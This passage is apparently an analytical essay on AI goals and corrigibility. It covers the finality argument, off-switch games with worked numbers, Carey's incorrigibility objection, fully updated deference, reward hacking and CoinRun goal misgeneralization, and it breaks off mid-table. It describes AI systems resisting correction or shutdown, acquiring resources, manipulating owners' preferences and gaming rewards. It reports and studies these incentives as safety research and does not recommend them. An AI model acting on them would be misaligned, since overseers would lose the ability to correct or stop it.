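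### Why an agent might keep its final goal

Many writers on AI think that a highly capable machine would keep whatever final goal it already had. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this reasoning the finality argument and attributes it to Omohundro, Bostrom and others. They assume that a rational agent has a well-defined final goal and judges every action by it, including the action of changing that goal. Changing it would make the agent less likely to achieve its present goal, so a rational agent will not do it. Only a higher goal could justify the change, and by definition no goal is higher than the final one.

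One can put this more exactly. Let $U$ measure how well things go by the agent's present goal, and $V$ how well they go by some other goal. If the agent keeps its goal, it will later choose the actions with the highest expected $U$. If it switches, it will choose actions for the sake of $V$, and as long as its options are the same, these cannot do better by $U$ than the actions it would otherwise have chosen. So

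$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] \geq E[U \mid \text{switch to } V].$$

Suppose a delivery robot would deliver 40 parcels tomorrow if it kept its current goal. If it switched to watching birds, it would see 500 birds and deliver three parcels that happened to be on its route. The robot compares the two options while its goal is still to deliver parcels, so it counts only parcels and prefers to keep that goal.

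The inequality can fail if switching changes the robot's options. If other robots shared their chargers only with bird-watchers, for instance, the robot might deliver more parcels in the long run by becoming a bird-watcher. Bostrom recognised such exceptions, where an agent changes its goals because of how others will respond. The main point still holds, because the agent judges the change by its present goal.

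If the finality argument is right, a machine can keep its goal without anyone directing it. Totschnig notes that the argument's supporters therefore fear an AI that relentlessly pursues an absurd goal, such as turning the universe into paper clips, and hope for one that serves humanity just as relentlessly. On this view, a machine that started with a poor version of its makers' purpose would keep that version.

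The same reasoning makes the machine harder for people to correct. An engineer who wants to give the delivery robot a new goal threatens the delivery of its parcels as much as a change of its own mind would, so the robot has a reason to stop her. Such a machine could serve its present aim very well while resisting correction. This supports Wiener's warning for a different reason, since people could have trouble changing even a slow machine.

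### Totschnig's answer

Totschnig argues that a general AI, meaning one that has a broad understanding of the world and of itself, as a person does, might change its final goal. He first considers two objections to the opposing view. The first is that people change their ultimate goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. His opponents can reply that evolution left people with a muddle of competing drives, so they never had a single final goal to change. The second is that never reconsidering a goal seems unintelligent, but his opponents can reply that this judges machines by human standards. Totschnig thinks both replies have some force, so he does not rest his case on these objections.

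Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's final goal depends on its understanding of the world, partly because the agent has to interpret the goal and its interpretation may change as it learns. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asked whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. An AI that decided it doesn't count would have a reason to stop making paper clips long before it had used up the universe.

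Petersen thought that a precise specification of a clip's alloy, shape and size might avoid the problem. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. If an order mentioned phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, a chemist today would have to decide whether to read it as its writers did or as they would have if they had known modern chemistry. Lawyers have long had a similar argument about how to interpret constitutions.

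Goals need interpretation, and a new interpretation may serve the original purpose better. A hospital that opened in 1850 to treat consumption had good reason to change its methods after 1882, when Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes the disease. Its doctors kept the founders' goal but understood it better. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will come to see the world, and that in practice its reinterpretations amount to full autonomy. The unpredictability is a serious worry, but if every reinterpretation counted as full autonomy, the hospital's doctors would have set themselves a new goal.

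Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects the AI to change its original goal on all four views.

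Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it is open to objections. An AI might understand why people think it pointless to fill the universe with paper clips and still go on making them, just as an atheist may know canon law thoroughly without feeling bound by it. Bostrom's supporters can also ask where the AI gets the values by which it judges its goal. If it already cared about those values, paper clips were never its final goal, and the finality argument applies to the values instead. If it discovers the values later, Totschnig needs to explain why the discovery would move it to act.

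He also concludes more than he set out to defend. He begins by claiming only that full autonomy is possible in principle, but ends by declaring unfounded both the fear of a paper-clip AI and the hope of keeping a human-level AI under control. If an AI could change its goal, people could not rely on it to keep serving them, which undermines the hope. But the fear remains, because some AI might never change its goal.

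Totschnig wrote in 2020 that existing systems were a poor guide to whether an AI would judge its own goal, because each understood only one domain, such as road traffic. Language models now deal with a wide range of subjects, including ethics, so his reason applies less to them. It is still disputed whether broad knowledge leads a system to judge its own goal. If Totschnig is right, people gave the system its original goal, but its behaviour may stop serving that goal, so his argument mainly concerns the system's present aim. The system might still conclude that helping people is a well-founded goal, in which case people would continue to benefit.

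### "Synthetic teleology"

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* claims that AI agents are already starting to do something of this kind. It uses the term "synthetic teleology" for an engineered capacity to represent, pursue and revise goals by repeated self-evaluation. Apart from its equations for planning and acting, the formal model consists of two steps:

$$\Delta_t = \text{Eval}(G_t, S_t)$$
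$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t, S_t, \Delta_t, E_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the system's representation of its goal at time $t$, and $S_t$ is the information it has registered about its surroundings, such as sensor readings or search results. The function Eval measures the discrepancy $\Delta_t$ between the two. The function $f$ then produces the next goal, given constraints $E_t$ such as budgets, safety rules and company policy.

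The paper's example is an agent whose goal is to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches some databases and finds very little on finance. Its evaluation module reports a large discrepancy between the planned survey and the available evidence, and the agent changes its goal to a general survey of agentic AI with a subsection on finance. The paper takes this to show that the agent has revised its objective and not only its actions. Omohundro or Bostrom could reply that both surveys were only sub-goals.

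The equations show how an engineer could build a system that updates its goal while it runs, but they place hardly any restriction on $f$. If $f$ always returns the old goal, the model describes a machine whose goal never changes. If $f$ lowers a thermostat's target temperature at eleven every night, the model describes an ordinary heating timer. A system can therefore fit the model without having a goal of its own in any interesting sense. The paper says that a system has its "own objective" when its goal works as an internal control variable and does not merely encode an outside task. It adds that having such an objective does not imply desire or consciousness, so this is much weaker than having a purpose in Jonas's sense.

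The model also takes its most important parts, Eval and $f$, as given. They stay the same while the goal changes, and the equations don't explain where they come from. In the paper's design for agents based on language models, engineers supply both. Evaluation is typically an extra prompt or a call to another model, and a separate goal-editing function revises the goal under safety and ethical requirements that people specify. A system that could also rewrite Eval and $f$ would be closer to what Totschnig has in mind, but this model does not describe one.

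Reducing the discrepancy is not always good. Suppose the irrigation controller's target is 30 per cent soil moisture and the soil is at 22 per cent, a gap of eight points. An engineer adds a rule that cuts the target by four points if the gap stays above five for three days. After three dry days the target is 26 per cent and the gap has halved, although no water has reached the maize.

The paper proposes several ways to measure how purposive a system is. One of them, "teleological coherence", measures whether goal revisions follow the evidence and reduce the discrepancy, and the controller's revision would score well on it. Another, "goal persistence", measures whether the goal stays close to its intended range after a disturbance. It could detect the mistake, but only if someone has specified that range. The survey agent has the same problem, since only the person who asked for a survey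 of finance can say whether a subsection is acceptable. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested the theory on a large scale in real organisations.

Synthetic teleology matters mainly for present aim, because a series of small revisions could take a system far from the end people gave it. But the paper's design could make correction easier. It suggests that the goal-editing function keep earlier versions of the goal, record a reason for each change and let people restore an old version. The farm's new tenant could then see that the target had fallen from 30 per cent to 26 and put it back.

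## The reply that machines still pursue goals set by people

An agent that broadens a survey of finance into a general survey has set a goal that nobody gave it. One reply is that such goals only serve a larger task that people set. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defends this reply because she wants to know who should be held responsible for what AI systems do.

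### Self-set goals as sub-goals

Popa takes two meanings of autonomous behaviour from a 2007 review of artificial life research, and neither requires full autonomy. Engineers often mean only operational autonomy, the ability to work unattended. Other researchers mean that a system acts to achieve goals in some environment, and perhaps also sets goals there. A chatbot with a fixed list of replies can work unattended, but it isn't autonomous in the second sense.

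Popa's main example is a program that uses machine learning to monitor a person's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and suggests a helpline when it finds them. When the information is ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Popa thinks the software's workings alone cannot explain this caution. It makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help and chose how the program should behave under uncertainty.

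Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system with the more demanding kind of autonomy identifies or pursues goals.
2. People set the system's overall goals when they plan, design and approve it.
3. Any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals, which help it deal with particular difficulties on the way to the overall goals.
4. Whatever agency the system has therefore depends on human goals.
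5. Moral responsibility for its behaviour therefore stays with people.

Popa accepts that AI systems are agents. She adopts an account of "minimal agency", on which an agent is distinct from its environment and acts in it by itself, according to a goal or norm. Animals qualify because they act for survival and reproduction, even if they cannot represent those goals. The mental-health program qualifies too, but its goals belong to the people behind it. Popa thinks the same would be true of artificial life forms that could reproduce, since researchers might have given them that ability to avoid building every generation from scratch.

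That last example is less convincing, because a synthetic creature that got hungry would have a need of its own, just as a cat synthesised in a laboratory would. The argument works better for trained models, which have no such needs.

### Agents that write their own task lists

Popa relied on a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey for the state of the technology. The review listed four high-level features of machine autonomy: working in unfamiliar domains, self-motivation, self-recovery and identifying one's own goals. Most of the approaches it covered lacked the last feature.

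That review is poor evidence about the agents of 2025 and 2026. A user can now ask a language-model agent to find out why a program crashes, and the agent will draw up its own list of tasks, run tests and drop the tasks that don't help. If choosing a sub-goal counts as identifying a goal, ordinary commercial software now does it.

Popa's argument largely survives this because it already allows for machines that set sub-goals. The agent runs a test because the test may help it find the crash that a person asked it to find. However, the argument needs to give users a larger role. The designers of the mental-health program knew what it was for, whereas the designers of a general-purpose agent don't know whether a customer will ask for a bug report or a wedding speech. The customer's request supplies the overall goal. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the goal still comes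 from the customer, though less directly.

The claim that all self-set goals are sub-goals is harder to defend. It might be true by definition, if any goal that arises in a designed system counts as a sub-goal of the design. But then it would also be true of a machine that turned against its designers, so we could learn nothing from it about how machines behave. Alternatively, it might mean that a system adopts goals only because they help with what people asked for, which could be false. A man may start saving to send his daughter to university and still be hoarding money years after she graduates, when saving no longer serves its original purpose. Experiments would have to show whether training produces goals like this in machines. Totschnig thinks that a general AI might replace its overall goal as well.

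Popa's argument is therefore much stronger on where a system's goals came from than on what it aims at now. She partly recognises this herself, saying that even if AI systems always involve human goals, people still have to check whether a system serves its goal effectively and whether they chose the right goal.

### Who answers for a learning machine

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". As Popa explains it, the programmer doesn't know the machine's exact code and cannot check it for errors. The environment shapes the machine's behaviour more than her initial programming does, and nobody can control each operation. It seems unfair to blame her for what the machine does, but there is no other obvious candidate.

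Popa replies that the gap appears only if one looks for a person who controlled every step. She would ask what people meant the machine to achieve and which other norms it should have respected. If a planetary rover learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole, it has failed at exploring, so its designers should add sensors or send a second machine to help it. A toy robot that learns to run around the flat and knocks a child over may entertain, but it breaks a safety norm. If the mental-health program wrongly classifies a user as recovered and she falls ill again, it has failed at monitoring. Those responsible may include its designers, the doctor who judged it suitable for her and the body that approved it.

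One advantage of this approach is that people can usually understand a system's goals even when they cannot understand its code. An investigator can compare what the mental-health program did with what it was meant to do, without tracing every calculation.

However, the examples combine two kinds of responsibility, the duty to fix a problem and blame for causing it. The rover's engineers should fix the problem, but whether they deserve blame for the first fall depends on whether they could have foreseen it. Popa agrees with Matthias that it is wrong to blame people for what they could not fully control. There may therefore still be harms for which nobody is to blame, even if somebody always has a duty to put things right. The law has long dealt with similar cases. In many places, the owner of a dog that unexpectedly bites a postman must compensate him, even if she took every reasonable care.

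### What an end makes necessary

Popa explains where a machine's overall goals come from, but not why the machine should end up with sub-goals that its makers would dislike. Fourie explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for a given end to be reached. For example, a saw must be hard if it is to cut. Fourie's own example is a bed. Wood has no tendency towards sleep, but a bed has to be stable, roughly level and a suitable size because someone wants to sleep on it.

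The same can happen with an AI system. If its training rewards planning far ahead and people then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to achieve its end, although no designer listed this as a goal. Self-preservation can arise in the same way, even without a fear of death, because a robot that has to bring someone coffee at eight can't do so if somebody has switched it off.

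Fourie also attributes some unwanted behaviour to chance. He uses Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Both men had a reason to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, unwanted behaviour may arise when a harmless request combines with an ability of the machine that nobody had considered, or when two companies' systems interact in a way neither company planned.

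Aristotle's remark that coincidences are rare suggests a way to tell the two sources apart. If an agent takes extra computing time in one run out of a thousand, it may be a coincidence. If it does so in most runs and under varied conditions, the extra time probably helps with something it is trying to do. A real coincidence isn't a goal, just as collecting a debt wasn't why the man went to the market. Fourie's phrase "instrumental-goal-like behaviours" is therefore more accurate than his later talk of instrumental goals that arise by accident.

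### Whether such goals can be eliminated

Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them, because they are ordinary features of complex artefacts, not bugs. This goes further than his argument allows. Whether a means is hypothetically necessary depends on the end, the period of time and the environment, so changing any of these may remove the necessity. A spare battery is useful to a delivery robot that plans a month ahead, but not to one that has a full battery and plans only ten minutes ahead. Fourie himself recommends shorter planning horizons to reduce the need for resources and self-preservation. His argument shows only that people cannot remove the means an end requires while leaving the end, the planning horizon and the environment unchanged.

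Many instrumental goals are also useful without being necessary. The delivery robot needs some electricity, but it does not need to control every charger in town. Controlling them all might slightly raise its chance of delivering every parcel, so a robot that had to maximise that chance would have a reason to try. A robot that only had to deliver most of its parcels on most days would have much less reason to do so.

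Researchers have also proposed designs that would keep a machine's end but remove its interest in staying switched on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three approaches:

- Indifference: engineers adjust the machine's reward so that it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown.
- Ignorance: the machine behaves as if nobody will ever shut it down, and so takes no precautions.
- Uncertainty: the machine doesn't know exactly what its reward is, and learns about it from people.

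*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for a machine with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. It could prefer delivering five parcels today to delivering four, but have no preference between stopping today and running until Friday. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), any such machine must be safe to turn off, must neither block nor force its own shutdown, and must still work well the rest of the time. Perhaps no design will meet all these demands in practice, but that would be a discovery about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the fact that AI systems are artefacts.

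Fourie is right that nobody can foresee every coincidence. Towns couldn't foresee every cause of fire either, but they still removed one by banning thatched roofs. Fourie's practical advice is to shape the ends and surroundings of AI systems so that the means they require are acceptable. That advice doesn't depend on the claim that elimination is impossible.

### When people's ends conflict

Popa's mental-health program might have to serve several people's ends at once. Suppose its developers trained it to match psychiatrists' ratings of risk, the company that sells it wants to keep its subscribers, a hospital offers it to patients to reduce emergency admissions, and one of those patients wants to sleep through the night. If the program tells her at three in the morning to go to hospital, it may be doing what it was trained to do and the opposite of what the hospital and the patient wanted.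 Fourie's account leads us to expect such conflicts but gives no rule for settling them.

No single ranking would suit every question. The training objective shaped the program's behaviour, so it is the first place to look for why the program sent her to hospital. Responsibility depends on what each group chose. The developers answer for the objective, and the hospital answers for offering the program to this patient. The patient's purpose seems most important for judging whether the program does any good, because the company and the hospital both presented it to her as care. They cannot excuse a failure of care by pointing to subscriptions or admissions. Popa adds that people may pursue goals other than the ones in their design plans, and she wants regulators to look for the difference.

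The reply that machines pursue human goals is less reassuring than it sounds, because those goals may not be shared by the people the machines affect. Spyware on a journalist's phone, for example, may do exactly what the people who put it there intended.

### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a way of building machines that would make the reply much stronger. He thinks the usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective is a mistake, because people are bad at stating exactly what they want, as King Midas was when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, quote his alternative, that machines should "pursue our objectives" while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would treat what people say and do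 as evidence about what they want.

Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), apply this to the instruction to fetch some coffee. The robot learns from the instruction that coffee is probably worth more to this person than it would otherwise have assumed, other things being equal. Coffee doesn't become the robot's supreme goal. If the nearest coffee were forty miles away, the robot would have a reason to check before setting off. The slides also discuss photo-labeling software. Conventional software treats all mistakes as equally bad, and might label a person as a gorilla. Software that was uncertain how bad each mistake would be could label the safe cases and answer "don't know" to the others.

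Popa's argument mainly concerns where a machine's goals come from, but Russell's proposal also concerns what the machine aims at now and whether people can correct it. If people changed their minds, a machine of this kind would try to adjust to what they now wanted. It would also have a reason to let them stop it, because their wish to stop it would be evidence that it was doing something they didn't want.

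### Why an uncertain machine would ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell made this last claim precise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only objective is a good outcome for that person, but it is uncertain how good its action would be.

Suppose a gardening robot is considering whether to cut down an old pear tree. With probability 0.6, the owner would like the extra light, and cutting the tree down would be worth +40 to her. With probability 0.4, she loves the tree, and cutting it down would be worth −60. The owner knows which is true.

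| The robot's choice | She wants light (0.6) | She loves the tree (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell the tree at once | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and let her decide | +40 | 0 | 24 |

The expected value of felling the tree at once is $0.6 \times 40 - 0.4 \times 60 = 0$, the same as switching off. If the robot asks, the owner will allow the felling only when she wants it, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 0 = 24$.

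More generally, let $U$ be the value of the action to the person. If she allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least zero, then

$$E[\text{ask}] = E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0).$$

Asking is never worse than the better of the other two choices, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains because the owner's answer depends on what she wants. If she tossed a coin instead, asking about the tree would again have an expected value of 0. For the same reason, the robot should respond differently to its owner reaching for the switch than to a power cut.

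The result can hold even when the robot is not evenly divided over whether a person would want it to act. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, the expected value is 10 for booking at once and 18 for asking first. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is already 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel, and asking first raises the expected value only from 40 to 40.5.

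### Mistakes, costs and private knowledge

The calculation for the pear tree relies on several assumptions:

- The robot cares only about what is good for the owner, and its beliefs about what she might want are reasonable.
- The owner knows what she wants, answers accordingly, and the robot understands her.
- The robot knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.
- Asking costs nothing, and there is only one decision to make.
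- Her answer is the robot's only source of further information.

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the value of asking about the tree falls to $24 - 48\varepsilon$, so the robot should still ask as long as she is wrong less than half the time. The threshold is much lower for a more confident machine. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, Neth calculates that a chance of about 1.2 per cent of a misleading answer is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. Alice's answer might mislead the assistant because it mishears her, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself.

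Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* also reports a result by Smitha Milli and others that, when people aren't perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows instructions literally. But a machine with strange beliefs might treat an adult like the toddler. Neth points out that Russell's proposal was meant to spare people from having to specify their values correctly. If a machine's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about those values, people have to get those beliefs right instead.

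Asking also takes time and attention. If the time and attention needed to answer the question about the tree were worth more than 24 to the owner, the robot would do better to switch itself off. Making a robot very uncertain in the hope that it will always ask isn't a good solution, because it may then be too unsure of what people want to be much use.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines a case where the machine has private knowledge. A woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while running new code is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks first, her best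 policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4.

In this case the assistant serves the woman better by sometimes acting without letting her decide, so always letting her correct it would leave her worse off on average, even though nobody has made a mistake. She might reasonably prefer that lower average if she doesn't fully trust the assistant. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the obvious remedy, giving the person more information, makes the machine's best policy less deferential.

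### An error the machine does not suspect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument assumes too much about the machine. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's simplest example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The machine considers both values equally likely and can learn more from the human's instructions. But in one machine out of ten, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

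A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because both figures are greater than 1. The result is −50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would be a mistake.

A machine's uncertainty about what people want protects them only against errors that the machine treats as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines people who believe they have programmed an AI to pursue their preferences. The AI then announces that it will fill the universe with paper clips in humanity's favourite colour, though it isn't quite sure which colour that is. The programmers' error was the goal of making paper clips, which the AI does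 not doubt.

Carey's objection is strong because people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. A machine programmed to obey every shutdown instruction, whatever it calculates, does better. The human can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the point at which the human could stop it, if it can. Carey also tests a version of indifference, in which the machine gets as much reward for shutting down as it would expect for carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

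### A machine with nothing left to learn

Another objection is that a machine may stop being uncertain about what its actions are worth. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain what its action is worth gains nothing by asking, and it will accept the person's decision only if it thinks she never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

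*Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to Russell's approach. An uncertain machine has a reason to learn what people want, for example by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act.

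Defenders of the approach can answer that a machine that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correcting. But Carey's faulty machine would stay wrong however much it learned, because it would interpret all the evidence with the wrong formula. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that watching people also has limits. If an action suits two goals equally well, seeing someone perform it does not establish which goal she has. The owner of the pear tree may rake up fallen fruit every autumn whether she loves the tree or is sick of it. A robot might never find out which by watching her, but it could ask.

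*Updated deference is not a strong argument* defends Russell's approach against this objection, but allows that the approach may have other problems that nobody can solve. A comment on the post explains that many researchers are still dissatisfied because they doubt that anyone can design a learning procedure that would reach the right answer even with unlimited evidence. They had hoped that machines that accept correction would make such a procedure unnecessary. If uncertainty makes a machine defer only until the evidence runs out, people still need the procedure.

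Neth concludes more generally that strong assumptions about how a machine reasons make it possible to prove that it will defer, but real machines may not meet those assumptions. Proofs that assume less apply to more machines but establish very little. He also notes that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The calculation for the pear tree therefore shows how a machine of a certain design would behave, but is not evidence that a language model would stop to ask.

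### Serving what people want

Neth also mentions the risk that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The gardening robot could spend a month persuading the owner that old trees are dangerous and then ask whether it should fell this one. She would say yes and mean it. This would be a version of Winner's reverse adaptation, with the robot influencing the preferences that are supposed to guide it.

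Wright and Sparks object even to a machine that learns people's preferences perfectly without changing them, because what people want isn't always good. They think a really intelligent machine would consider which ends are worth pursuing, not only how to achieve the ends people have. Suppose the owner wants the pear tree felled only because her neighbour is fond of it. Russell's machine might also consider the neighbour's wishes, but it would still be working from what people want. The machine Wright and Sparks have in mind might decide that spite is no reason to cut down a tree. It might well be right, but it would then be refusing to serve the owner's purpose.

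## How optimisation can keep the stated objective and miss the purpose

Engineers do not build most AI systems on Russell's plan. They write down a fixed objective, and then they train a system, or search through many candidates, for whatever meets that objective best. The result can still fail the people who wanted it. Three different gaps can cause this, and the irrigation controller could fall into any of them:

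- Purpose and objective: if a leaking pipe keeps the soil around the probe wet, the moisture reading stays perfect while the farmer's maize dies.
- Objective and learned goal: an engineer replaces the controller's fixed rule with a program that learns from last summer's records when to open the valve. Last summer the soil always dried out by mid-afternoon, so the program learns to water at three o'clock. It meets the objective until a heatwave dries the soil by noon.
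- Weak and strong optimisation: a farmer who tries ten controllers and buys the one with the best readings will probably get a good one. A manufacturer who searches ten million designs for the best readings may end up with one that dribbles water onto the probe.

### Objectives that leave something out

Wiener's 1960 warning about the bottle factory concerned the gap between purpose and objective. Fourie summarises a more recent classification by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt of three ways a reward can differ from what its designers want. An ambulance service, for example, might measure the right things but weight them wrongly, giving speed too much importance relative to safe driving. It might measure a substitute for what it cares about, such as the time until an ambulance arrives instead of the time until a patient gets treatment. Or it might measure the right thing in only some of the places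 that matter, such as the city but not the villages.

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention an early example from 2016, an agent that learned to play a racing video game and got a high score without completing the course. The designers could have fixed that by changing the reward, but this does not help when a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

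### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave what they call the first empirical demonstrations of this problem. They used small networks and simple games, so the results are now mainly of historical interest and aren't evidence about current models, but the main experiment isolates the problem very well.

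In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A program generates new levels, so an agent trained on the game cannot succeed by memorising a few. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

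The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that goes right earn the same points on every training level, so nothing in the training favours one over the other. Going right appears easier to learn. *CoinRun*, a follow-up from 2023, describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, but even a million levels with the coin on the right would give it no information about what to do when the coin is elsewhere. The paper also describes a method that lets an agent keep learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, in the hope of correcting its goal.

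When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The problem is harder to solve than these results suggest, because the researchers had created the ambiguity themselves and so knew which feature to vary, whereas an engineer who had never thought about the coin's position would not have known to change it.

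### When a wrong goal differs from mere incompetence

An agent that fell into the first pit would also earn nothing, and nobody would say that it had learned the wrong goal. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

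An agent has misgeneralised its goal when it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, its path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward $R$ than if the path comes from a "device" $d$, a policy that is not optimising anything. The first probability is averaged over the possible rewards, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand.

This definition relies on behaviour alone, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did, so it faces Taylor's difficulty about which goal to name. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than going right. Further tests favoured "go right", but other descriptions may fit too. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training made the gem the wrong answer, so if that choice was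 a mistake, it was one only because the designers had lines in mind.

A third game bears on Popa's claim that the goals machines set for themselves are only sub-goals. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them took time. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means to opening chests, the goal a person had set, but it kept collecting them when doing so no longer simply served that goal.

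### The comparison with evolution

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. In the ancestral environment, good food and love usually went with surviving children, and they were much easier to learn from because people could tell whether a meal was good decades before they could count their grandchildren. A learned substitute is not always a defect. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work by Singh and others, who found that an agent with limited experience often does better at the real task if it trains on a substitute reward.

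The analogy with natural selection shows that a powerful selection process can produce agents that pursue something other than what it selected for. It does not show how often this will happen in machines. An engineer can adjust a network after each attempt and add the training cases it lacked, whereas natural selection cannot step in to correct a child who prefers sweets to vegetables. Natural selection also has no purpose, so the analogy does not show a failure to serve anyone's purpose.

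### Choosing the best of a thousand

An imperfect measure can remain useful even under strong selection. Suppose a plant breeder grows 1,000 lines of maize, each in its own plot, and keeps the line with the highest yield. Her score $U$ for each line is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, which reflects how good the plot was. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

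The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning score is about $1.41 \times 3.24 = 4.6$. Quality and luck have the same distribution, so each accounts on average for half of any given score:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3. The breeder should expect the line to do worse when she plants it again, because half of its apparent advantage was luck. But 2.3 is still far above the average of 0, and it is about 70 per cent of the 3.24 she could have got by knowing every line's quality exactly. The measure still serves the breeder's purpose, even though it is wrong about almost every line. Choosing from a million lines would raise the true quality to about 3.4.

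Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For instance, the clerk who records the yields might occasionally misplace a decimal point. The winner among a thousand lines may then be an ordinary line with a typing error. The table compares normal errors of two sizes with errors from a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The last two rows have the same standard deviation, so they differ because of the shape of the error distribution, not the errors' typical size.

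| Error in the score | Winning score, 1,000 lines | True quality | Winning score, 1,000,000 lines | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
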